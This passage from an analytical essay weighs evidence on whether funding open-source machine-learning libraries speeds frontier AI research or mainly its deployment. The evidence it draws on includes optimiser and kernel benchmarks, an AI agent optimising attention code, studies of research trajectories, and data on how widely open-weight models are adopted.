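In February 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW, the standard optimiser. Kimi K2 used a modified version in July 2025, nine months after the contest. A twofold gain would be worth about 93 days. However, Moonshot was judging its own method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared optimisers of this kind with a carefully tuned AdamW and found that their advantage shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A gain of 1.1 times is worth 13 days.

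| Method | First public version | Large model that used it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 (its backward pass) | 9 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (as KDA) | 19 months |

These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often public work reaches a leading model. They also come from companies that publish their methods, and OpenAI or Anthropic might have used similar ideas earlier, later or not at all.

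PyTorch added Muon to its standard optimisers only in autumn 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2. Moonshot's engineers didn't need the packaged version, which mostly helped people with less time or expertise. That supports Rai's view of what libraries do. But the contest ran on PyTorch, and a framework that lets anyone test an optimiser within minutes probably helped people find Muon. Paying to add a known method to a library may therefore speed up diffusion, while paying for the underlying framework may speed up both diffusion and research.

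### Do frontier developers need the free versions?

By their own account, the richest AI companies use at least some open-source libraries, which weakens the objection that they write private software and so gain little from the public kind. When OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in January 2020, it said the change had cut the time needed to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. Anthropic's March 2024 documentation for its Claude 3 models lists PyTorch, JAX and Triton among its core frameworks. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX and its internal Pathways system.

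OpenAI's statement is the most relevant because it describes faster research, not faster deployment. But it is old, and OpenAI published no supporting measurements. Adopting a complete framework is also a much bigger change than any grant would make to PyTorch now. None of these statements rules out better private kernels underneath, and companies have since become more secretive.

*FlashAttention-4* provides more recent evidence. Some of its authors work at Meta, and its project page thanks Meta and xAI for computing time. These companies would have had less reason to help if their own kernels had already been clearly better. In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah used an extension of Triton to improve on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*). Two of the three work at Meta. For the kind of attention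 that language models use to generate text, their forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's and their backward pass was 8.0% faster. If attention again takes a fifth of training time, a 7.3% gain saves about two days.

Companies can also benefit from free code without running it. Nvidia worked with the FlashAttention-4 team to put some of the team's techniques into cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library, and the latest version of cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4. A developer that uses only cuDNN therefore got much of the gain. This weakens the objection that private software makes public work irrelevant to the frontier. But FlashAttention-4's lead over cuDNN lasted only months, so a grant for a faster kernel would mostly bring the gain forward.

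A company may instead keep its improvements to itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes in its main model that efficiency gains spread to all developers, but acknowledges this is a simplification. A frontier company might have secret algorithms, private data, or software that only works well with its own models and chips. The more progress comes from these sources, the less a shared library can add.

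For serving models, the free software seems competitive. The vLLM project reports that DigitalOcean, a cloud company, used vLLM to give each user 230 tokens per second from DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers reported. DigitalOcean also ranked first for Qwen3.5 among 12 providers that the firm Artificial Analysis measured. These results are for open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders run their models, so outsiders can't make the same comparison with those companies' private software.

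### How much of past progress came from code

Libraries seem to have contributed little to the algorithmic progress that studies have measured. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch from older networks to transformers, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. Neither was a faster kernel or depended on one particular library.

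The studies also largely miss the effect of faster kernels. They usually count the arithmetic operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance. FlashAttention needs slightly more operations than the usual code, so it looks slightly worse by this measure, even though it was more than five times as fast. Its benefit is counted as extra computing instead. The small role of kernels in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that kernels don't matter.

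The difference also affects whether a gain grows with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a line that rises with the logarithm of training compute. In its main version, new methods shift the whole line, so they help small and large projects equally. A faster kernel fits this version. Transformers fit an alternative in which new methods make the line steeper, because their advantage grew with compute.

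Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this alternative, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, a donor could speed up the discovery of an excellent method without bringing stronger AI much sooner.

### AI that writes its own kernels

If AI can write fast code on request, companies may have less need to share it. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, The Next Web reported. This self-reported figure doesn't separate code that replaces a library from code that calls one.

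*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. Their team at Nvidia asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention on the B200. The agent could read manuals, edit code, run it and study what slowed it down. Code that produced wrong results scored zero, however fast it ran. Over seven days without human help, the agent tried more than 500 approaches and kept 40 versions.

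For the attention that text generation uses, the agent's best kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Human experts had spent months on both competing kernels. For the other main kind of attention, where each token can also draw on later ones, the advantage was small on long texts and indistinguishable from noise on shorter ones. The agent adapted its kernel to another common form of attention in 30 minutes. The tests covered only the forward pass, so they don't establish that training would be faster.

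The agent mostly built on the free library rather than replacing it. Its reference material included the source code of FlashAttention-4, and the researchers timed its work with a script from the same project. A company could now take a public kernel, have an agent improve it for one model and one chip, and keep the result private. The public version would still be useful as a starting point and for checking that the new code was correct. This favours grants for clear reference code and thorough tests over grants for the last few per cent of speed.

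The most popular kernels also have little room left to get faster. FlashAttention-4 already uses 71% of the chip's computing capacity, so no later version can be more than 1.4 times as fast on that chip. Less popular code has more room to improve. For Gated DeltaNet, the agent's kernels were up to 4.1 times as fast as those in *Flash Linear Attention*.

Even so, a shared library saves more than the effort of writing code. If every company had its own AI-written kernels, each would have to test them, update them for new chips and find the rare errors that its tests had missed. With a shared library, one user's bug report helps all users. This probably benefits hospitals and small companies most, since frontier developers are better able to check private code and have more to gain from customising it. If so, AI-written code would shift the benefit of shared libraries further towards deployment,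 unless the agents and the frontier developers' own tools came to depend on those libraries even more.

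## Interviews and publication records: how tools steer research

Benchmarks measure how much a tool helps with a given task. Libraries may also affect which tasks researchers choose, and over several years that effect could matter more than saving a few days on a training run.

### What 23 practitioners said

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) examined the role of free libraries, partly through interviews. All 23 interviewees called the libraries a crucial part of their work, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary of the research. The summary describes three effects: standardisation, easier experiments and the growth of communities.

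Standardisation means most people settle on the same tools. In 2016, Theano, MXNet, Caffe2, Torch and TensorFlow all had many users. By 2022, every interviewee used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Several had switched to PyTorch because TensorFlow originally required them to define a whole computation before running any of it. PyTorch runs each line as the program reaches it, which is easier to learn and debug. TensorFlow later adopted the same style.

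Easier experiments save time and can also make new designs practical. A Tree-LSTM, for example, is a network whose shape follows the grammar of each sentence, so the computation differs from one sentence to the next. That suits a framework that runs line by line. Older frameworks made such designs awkward, but Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell go too far in calling them previously "unimaginable" there, since Google released an add-on for TensorFlow in 2017 that could handle them. The benefit of line-by-line frameworks here went to research and not to deployment, which Rai's claim doesn't allow for.

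The communities around libraries answer questions, write teaching material and tell the developers what to fix. The interviewers also heard several stories of users who became major contributors and then got jobs with the company behind the library, but they didn't count how often this happened.

Interviews are good evidence of why people changed frameworks, because people remember what frustrated them, but much weaker evidence of what they would have discovered with other tools. Everyone in the study used the popular frameworks, so there was no comparison group, and 23 people are too few to estimate the size of any effect.

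Langenkamp's 2022 master's thesis, which has the same title as the paper, did estimate that each dollar invested in open-source machine-learning software corresponded to at least $100 of economic value, for a total of $30 billion that year. This implies total investment of about $300 million at most. But the estimate is an average over all the software, including the first version of PyTorch, so an extra dollar for a mature library could achieve far less. It also doesn't separate the value of deployment from that of research.

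### Do good tools keep deep learning on top?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that good libraries have reinforced deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks, more than its scientific merits justify. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, a leading free program for automated planning. A planner is given the current situation, a goal and the possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, such as delivering a set of parcels with a few lorries.

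PyTorch users can usually find the answer to a problem with one web search. Fast Downward users had to download a compressed archive and configure the program by hand. When the two researchers searched for solutions to Fast Downward bugs, they mostly found nothing and had to use the project's forum. They attribute the difference to PyTorch's team of full-time engineers.

The job market could then reinforce the advantage of better tools. If deep learning is easy to use, more companies adopt it and hire people who know it, so more students learn it and more engineers improve the tools. More than 15,000 job ads on Indeed mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning.

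The job figures fit this argument, but they would look much the same if companies simply found that deep learning worked better. The timing is also evidence against tools as the original cause. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, before TensorFlow or PyTorch existed, and the team behind it wrote its own code for graphics chips. Good libraries probably widened a lead that deep learning already had. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell accept that the two causes are hard to separate. They found in interviews that small inconveniences affected people's choice of framework, and inferred from this that inconvenience also affects the choice of research problem.

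If they are right, a grant's effect depends on which tool it funds as well as on its size. Money for PyTorch would strengthen the approach behind today's leading models, while the same money for a planner such as Fast Downward might draw a few researchers towards a different approach. Fast Downward has so little support that one paid engineer would make a visible difference.

### The predictions for 2027

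Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell published five predictions with probabilities, most of which come due in 2027.

| Prediction | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX are two of the top three frameworks on the website Papers with Code (outside China) | 75% | Probably right in substance, but Meta closed the website in 2025 |
| Python is the most popular language for machine learning | 90% | Almost certainly right |
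| ONNX becomes the dominant common format for describing models | 70% | Looks wrong for large language models |
| None of the five largest publicly disclosed language models is open source, 2023–2027 | 80% | Wrong on the most natural reading |
| The three most popular platforms for data tools are largely proprietary | 70% | Hard to settle without an agreed ranking |

ONNX is still common for smaller models, but developers of large language models usually release the weights and rely on model code written for PyTorch, Transformers or vLLM.

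The 80% forecast is the most interesting failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so Kimi K3, whose weights are free to download, is very likely among the five largest models whose size is public. The forecast might still be correct if "open source" must include the training data and code, or if the five largest include models of undisclosed size. But it clearly underestimated how far companies would go in giving away large models. Far more people can now work directly on a model close to the frontier than the forecast implied, which affects any view of how tools steer research.

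The two researchers' qualitative prediction was more accurate. They expected more software for serving large pre-trained models, and vLLM appeared the following year.

### The hardware lottery

Tools can also steer research through the chips they support. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2021 that an idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. She called this the hardware lottery. Neural networks are an example, since researchers had many of the main ideas by the 1980s but lacked chips that could run large networks quickly.

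*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, later measured one source of the problem. It tested whether functions from the three main frameworks still worked on another type of chip, comparing an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) with a TPU, which Google designed for machine learning.

The team listed every function in each framework, including 2,898 in PyTorch, and counted how often each appeared in a large collection of Python files from GitHub. They then took the 20 most common functions and five random ones from each tenth of the frequency ranking. Removing duplicates and functions without a suitable test left 63 to 65 per framework. This method also covers rarely used functions, which an unusual research idea may depend on. For each function, the researchers adapted the framework's own tests to run on a single chip.

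| Framework | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

On the TPU, 17% of the PyTorch functions failed completely and 27% failed some of their tests. The most popular functions did no better than the rest. Functions often failed because nobody had written TPU code for the operation or because the chip didn't support the required type of number. JAX did well because Google had developed it with TPUs in mind.

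Functions that worked could still be very slow. Mince and colleagues compared the speed of 43 PyTorch functions, leaving out tests that failed on either chip. All 43 were slower on the TPU, and 35 (81.4%) were more than ten times slower. A sorting function slowed from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. These figures exaggerate the slowdown in a real project. The tests finished within moments, so preparing the code and moving the data probably took up a much larger share of the time than they would in a training run that lasts for weeks.

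The results are out of date because they come from tests of PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, on a TPU design from 2018. Google has since started a project called TorchTPU to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and vLLM can also serve models on TPUs. Finding today's failure rate would require running the same tests on current versions.

Even in 2023, the study measured an obstacle but not its consequences, such as ideas that researchers gave up because their code wouldn't run. The recent methods that reached leading models do partly fit Hooker's argument. Muon, for instance, relies on operations that suit graphics chips. But we would also need to know how many good ideas failed because they needed operations that don't.

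Poor portability was never much of a problem for Google's own frontier models, since Google trains them with JAX. It mainly restricted outsiders who had PyTorch code and access to TPUs. Funding a fix would have given them more choice, although chip makers have their own reasons to do this work.

### A cheap sensor that replaced specialist work

The Kinect, a $150 motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox console on 4 November 2010, provides better evidence of how researchers respond when a tool automates part of their work. Previously, researchers who wanted computers to track movement had written complex software to calculate depth from ordinary camera images. Some used 3D cameras, which cost $10,000 to $20,000 and still required a lot of custom code. A novice could get usable 3D data with a Kinect.

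Microsoft's Kinect sensor became useful for research only with free software. Adafruit, an electronics company, offered $1,000 for an open-source driver that would connect the Kinect to other devices. After Microsoft mentioned the police in its response, Adafruit doubled the prize to $2,000. A Spanish student won it within a week. Many people were competing, so somebody would probably have written a driver soon even without the money.

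Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used the surprise as a natural experiment. They studied computer science and electrical engineering publications from 2007 to 2014. The "insiders" had published on motion sensing before the launch, and the "newcomers" did so only afterwards. Furman and Teodoridis compared each group with researchers who had similar records before the launch but didn't work on motion sensing.

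| Change after the launch, relative to similar researchers | Insiders | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

Once the tool was available, the insiders published slightly more and on a wider range of topics. Those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their work the most. One insider adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. A researcher said in an interview that the field was moving from obtaining motion data to using it in areas such as robotics.

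The estimated gains for newcomers are probably too high. Researchers counted as newcomers only if they published on motion sensing after the launch, and people who write more papers are more likely to have one on any given subject. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers doesn't remove this bias, because researchers ambitious enough to enter a new field may have been about to publish more in their old one anyway. The insiders' 9% is more reliable because their group was fixed before the Kinect appeared. Furman and Teodoridis also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of the Kinect's low price and publicity.

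Like a machine-learning library, the Kinect replaced code that specialists had written for each project. But its release, like TensorFlow's, was a much more sudden change than a typical grant brings. Academics can also change subject more freely than employees at a frontier developer, where managers decide what to build. The case is therefore a better guide to how a new library might affect universities than to how another year of PyTorch funding would affect OpenAI. More papers on more topics also don't necessarily mean that the best motion-sensing systems improved faster.

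### Building models or applying them

Ready-made models might change research in the same way, by leading people to ask what they can do with a model instead of how to build a better one. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers that cited foundation models, large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. The study used a language model to classify the text around each citation, because many papers mention a model without using it.

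Between 2016 and 2024, the share of all scientific papers that used such a model unchanged rose from 0.05% to 1.1%. The share that customised one, usually by training it further on the researchers' own data, rose from 0.004% to 0.3%. Customisation grew proportionally faster over the period, although it started from almost nothing. More recently, plain use grew faster in chemistry and biology. In 2023, an estimated 60,500 papers used a model unchanged and 20,700 customised one.

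Models with open weights made up 78% of those that scientists adopted from 2019 onwards. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed ones. Open weights made customisation more common, though part of the gap may exist because teams that plan to retrain a model have a good reason to choose an open one.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides newer data from 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin treats the use of a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, as a rough sign of applied work, and the use of several as a sign of research on AI itself. The share of papers that used only one family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026.

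We would expect the opposite if researchers were giving up the study of models just to apply them. But the measure has probably become less accurate. A medical team can now choose from many good models, and if it tests three before picking one, its paper would count as research on AI. Neither study follows individual researchers from one kind of work to the other, so we can't tell whether people who used to build models now apply them.

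The newer data also show that free access alone doesn't attract researchers. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of the one-family papers, and Qwen accounted for half of these. Meta's Llama, which is also free to download, fell from 12.0% of one-family papers in 2025 to 8.6%. After adjusting for date and field, authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, mostly because they chose Chinese ones. Dunivin concludes that researchers look for a good mix of quality, price and language support, and that openness itself may matter little.

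These studies count models, and libraries barely appear in them. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which measures how long scientists keep using a model, excludes training software such as Megatron-LM because scientists cite it as a technique rather than adopt it as a research tool. A paper on cell images might depend on PyTorch at every step and never cite it. The results therefore give some idea of what people do once AI becomes easy to use, but they don't measure what library funding adds.

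### Fewer people at the frontier, or more?

Easy tools could slow frontier research by giving talented people something more attractive to do. The insider who turned to malaria made this kind of move, and the thousands of job advertisements for deep learning suggest that companies pay people well to do so. However, the Kinect insiders published more papers overall as they broadened their work. Most scientists who use ready-made models also wouldn't otherwise have been building better ones. For example, a biologist who adapts an image model to count cells was probably using older image software before, not working at OpenAI.

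The same tools could speed up frontier research by bringing in people who go on to improve models. Some library users in the interviews became major contributors, and research activity on GitHub rose after the release of LLaMA. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, found that machine-learning papers favoured open-weight models because the researchers wanted to improve training and adapt the models. These researchers are more likely than biologists to find methods that work elsewhere.

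Most new users, though, work far from the frontier. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists typically use models three to six years old. In 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted. Vision models made up 62% of adoptions over the period, and improving an old image classifier is unlikely to help train the next large language model.

The net effect on general-methods research depends on how many newcomers move into it from applications. Suppose 1,000 people work on general methods and 5% of them, or 50, switch to applications because tools have made that work easier. If the tools also attract 20,000 new users and one in 200 later works on general methods, that research gains 100 people. If only one in 1,000 does, it gains 20, fewer than it lost. These numbers are invented, and the studies don't measure the real ones. The example also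 treats everyone as equally productive, but the 50 who leave may be experts, and the newcomers may lack the chips to test their ideas at a useful scale.

There is better evidence that easy tools attract more people than that they draw experts away. Most of the newcomers apply models, at least at first, which supports Rai's view that the main effect is on diffusion. The smaller number who improve models could still affect frontier capabilities. Donors have some influence over how many there are, since a guide to adapting a model for X-rays will attract different people from a toolkit for testing new optimisers.

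## Adoption data: what holds deployment back

Easy tools mostly attract people who apply existing models, and a library helps them with only some of the work. Before a working model is in daily use, somebody has to reimplement the method, find an affordable way to run it, build it into a product and get an organisation to change its working practices. How far library funding can speed up deployment depends on how much of the delay comes from each of these steps.

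### Reimplementing the method

Papers with public code spread further, at least among researchers. *Position*, a 2026 paper about verifying published results, looked at papers accepted by five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Those with official public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) also found higher citation rates for machine-learning papers with available code, and for papers whose results others had reproduced.

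Papers with released code may be cited more for reasons other than the code. Strong research groups may be more likely both to release code and to write papers that people would cite anyway. Researchers may also take more care over the code for ideas they expect to be popular. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the most-cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, consistently included open-source code. We would expect to see this whether the code itself attracted citations or these other factors explained them.

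*How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that the link with citations was especially strong when the code was popular. One example is GumTree, a tool for comparing versions of a program. Several later papers relied on it, and the original paper had 320 citations. According to the study, such data can't establish the cause, though usable code plausibly helped. Citations also reflect use by researchers rather than deployment in places like hospitals or banks.

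Little of this delay is left for the best-known models. vLLM, for example, supported Kimi K3 on the day it was released. Companies are also quick to offer such models to customers. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports, using data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, that almost every model there now has several companies serving it. The number of active pairings of a model and a company serving it grew from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342 by the autumn.

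The larger gap is probably in methods whose inventors publish no code. *Position* reports that fewer accepted papers now come with code, while the number of projects that acknowledge building on other people's code has hardly changed in three years. A donor could pay programmers to add neglected methods to a library. But some are neglected because nobody needs them, so the donor would have to choose methods that people would use.

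### Running the model cheaply

A library like vLLM can cut the cost of running a model only for people who have its weights. If the best model is closed, everyone else must wait for an open-weight model of similar quality. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured this wait on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. For each week, they took the best closed model and counted the weeks until an open one matched its score. The average wait fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

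These averages understate how long open models take to catch up with a closed model after its release. If an open model catches up 26 weeks after a closed one comes out, the remaining wait falls from 26 weeks to zero over that period and averages about 13. An average of 13 weeks is therefore compatible with a lag of about six months.

That is close to more recent estimates for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites a US government assessment from May 2026 that put them about eight months behind the leading American models, and another estimate of six to nine months. Kimi K3 came out two months after the assessment and, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, so the lag may have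 shrunk on some tasks. A serving library can't shorten this lag, which depends on how soon somebody trains a comparable open-weight model.

Once an open equivalent exists, prices can fall fast. In summer 2025, Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for the April version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it also did better on a coding test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, so the price of performance at least as good as GPT-4.1's had fallen by 91% within months. Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices of open models mainly to competition, since any company with enough chips can offer them. Free serving software makes it easier to enter that competition.

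This is a single pair of models, and average prices are a poor measure of what a fixed level of performance costs. The average price paid on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. Some of that drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, and some from programs that repeatedly send the same text, for which companies charge much less. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), published by the software company Vercel, reports that the average price on Vercel's similar service rose by almost 20% in May 2026, stayed flat in June and fell by 13.6% in July.

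Lower prices increase use. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog analysis of OpenRouter data by whoisnnamdi, estimated a price elasticity of almost exactly one, meaning that halving a model's price roughly doubles its use. If a better library let a company serve 20% more requests with the same chips, and the company passed on the whole saving, people would use the model about 20% more. But some of that added use would come from customers switching from other models, so total use across all models would rise by less.

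Price also can't explain most of the recent growth. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about half a trillion tokens a week to 164 trillion while the price fell by a factor of 5.5. At an elasticity of one, the lower price would account for 5.5-fold growth, leaving roughly 60-fold growth unexplained. During this time, OpenRouter became more popular, and agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) came to produce most of the traffic.

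### Why cheaper open models went unused

Cost does not appear to be the main obstacle to deployment. Nagle and Yue found that customers did not rush to cheaper open models like Qwen 235B when these became available. From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and brought in about 4% of the revenue, although they cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as well on GPQA. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones, although the results were not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

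Customers across the whole market would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing each closed model with an open one that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, wherever one existed. This figure is very rough, since it extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handled only about 1% of the market, and benchmark scores leave out much that customers care about.

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons why companies don't switch to cheaper open models, but can't tell how much each one matters. A company may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model. It may want a large supplier it can sue, or worry about the security of a foreign model. Other companies may not know that a cheaper model has overtaken theirs, or may wrongly believe that an open model exposes their data. A library could reduce the work of switching, but it can't provide legal protection and would do little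 to correct false beliefs.

A lack of software for running the models is an especially poor explanation here. OpenRouter's customers mostly chose closed models, even though they could reach open ones through the same interface and other companies ran the models for them.

By 2026, the pattern had changed. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives figures for spring and early summer, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives them for August. The September figures from Vercel's service come second-hand from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

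| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | – | Vercel |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| September 2026 | Vercel | 71% | 23% | Banyan Hill |
| Late September 2026 | OpenRouter | 60% | 26% | OnlyCFO |

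Nagle and Yue's finding about use is therefore out of date for these two services, though most spending still goes to closed models.

The change on OpenRouter seems more likely to have come from open models becoming good enough for routine work than from a bigger price advantage. OnlyCFO reports that customers moved jobs such as sorting text, extracting data and simple coding to cheaper models. The price advantage actually shrank. Open models had 60% of the tokens and 26% of the spending in September 2026, so an open-model token cost about a quarter as much as a closed one, compared with a sixth in 2025. Serving libraries improved during the same year and probably helped, but free ones already existed when hardly anybody was switching.

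These figures may not hold for other companies. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* points out that Vercel's customers are not typical of the market and that its service exists to make switching easy. Neither service counts models that companies run on their own chips. Token share can also mislead, because an agent that resends a long document at every step uses far more tokens than a person asking one difficult question.

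### Fitting the model into a product

A model that is cheap to run still needs software around it. *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how much software is needed, using open-source products because their code could be inspected in full. The study covered only software for ordinary users that contained at least one trained model, which excluded libraries, research code and tools for programmers.

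Such products were hard to find. The researchers started with 430,902 projects on GitHub that had more than 50 stars (the site's version of a bookmark) and recent updates. They removed those whose descriptions contained words like "tutorial" or "framework", which left 300,508. Of these, 26,386 had code for a user interface, and 11,257 of those showed signs of machine learning. The researchers inspected about 4,000 by hand and ended up with 262 products. Very few public machine-learning projects seem to become something an ordinary person could use, although many were never meant to.

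They then examined 30 of the products in detail, spending 10 to 15 hours on each. The sample included Seek, an app that identifies plants and animals, and Jitsi Meet, a video-conferencing program that can recognise facial expressions. The average product had 971,000 lines of ordinary code and 23,000 lines of machine-learning code, so machine learning made up 2.3% of the code. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 564,000 lines for a whole product, which would make the share about 4%.

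If every line of code took equally long to write, a library that eliminated the work of writing machine-learning code would shorten a twelve-month project by only one or two weeks. But machine-learning code may be much harder to write. If each line of it took ten times as long as a line of other code, the same library would save two to four months.

The line counts probably understate what libraries have already achieved, because replacing thousands of lines with one call to PyTorch shrinks machine learning's share of a product's code. The low share is therefore partly a sign that libraries work, and it is a better guide to how much further improvements could save than to the value of existing libraries.

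Other findings also suggest that most of the remaining work is outside model training. Thirteen of the 30 products relied entirely on models that other people had trained, and in 13 the model was an optional extra. Faceswap, a program for making deepfakes, had a working model a year before its developers added a graphical interface that ordinary users could handle, and faster model training would not have shortened that delay.

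Libraries could still help with some neglected tasks. Of the 92 main contributors whose background Nahar and colleagues could identify, 74 were software engineers and only 10 specialised in machine learning. Of the 30 products, 8 had tests for their models, and only one monitored how its model performed in use. In 12 products, developers often had to change the machine-learning code and the ordinary code together. In a speech-recognition program, for example, the model's code directly controlled a button on the screen, so redesigning the button meant editing the model's code. Tools that made testing easier and kept the two kinds of code separate might help such teams more than a faster kernel.

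Money for running costs might help too. The developers of 27 of the 30 products didn't try to earn anything from them, and Nahar and colleagues think bills for computing and hosted models may stop some developers from expanding their products or starting at all. They point out that funders often support open-source programming but rarely cover these bills.

The researchers chose the 30 products for variety and warn against generalising from them statistically. The products resemble the work of small start-ups more than a bank's internal systems. Today, many developers would use a hosted language model instead of training their own model, leaving even less machine-learning code for a library to replace.

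### Changing the organisation

After code is written, somebody still has to review it, release it and persuade people to use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much these later steps matter by studying more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub who had started using AI coding tools. They compared each one with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. Programmers who appear not to use AI today would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them use it privately.

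The tools increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Programmers who used all the tools made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, while releases rose by 30%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the release figure excludes fully autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%.

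Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do after the code is written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the consequence:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

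Here $Y$ is finished software, $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it. All three start at 1, and the exponent comes from $1 - 1/0.25 = -3$. If code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, finished software rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. With the Cobb-Douglas formula that METR used for research, the same 180% increase in code would raise finished software by 67%.

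AI tools are an imperfect comparison for libraries because they produce more code for people to check. A good library reduces that work, since thousands of other users have already tested it, so it might help reviewers as well as programmers. A bank would still have to decide whether to trust a model with loan applications.

More software also didn't lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The rise was sharp in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of AI's practical value.

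Surveys of firms suggest adoption is still spreading slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies can evidently use more AI for a year without much visible change in profit, though profit is a late and noisy measure of successful deployment.

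OpenRouter's customers all have access to the same models and the same interface, but their usage has grown at different rates. Among start-ups built around AI that already spent at least $100 on the service in September 2025, token use grew 18-fold in 2026, compared with about fivefold among large organisations. A lack of tools can't easily explain this difference. Internal organisation may not explain all of it either, since start-ups often grow fast anyway.

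### Is there still an overhang?

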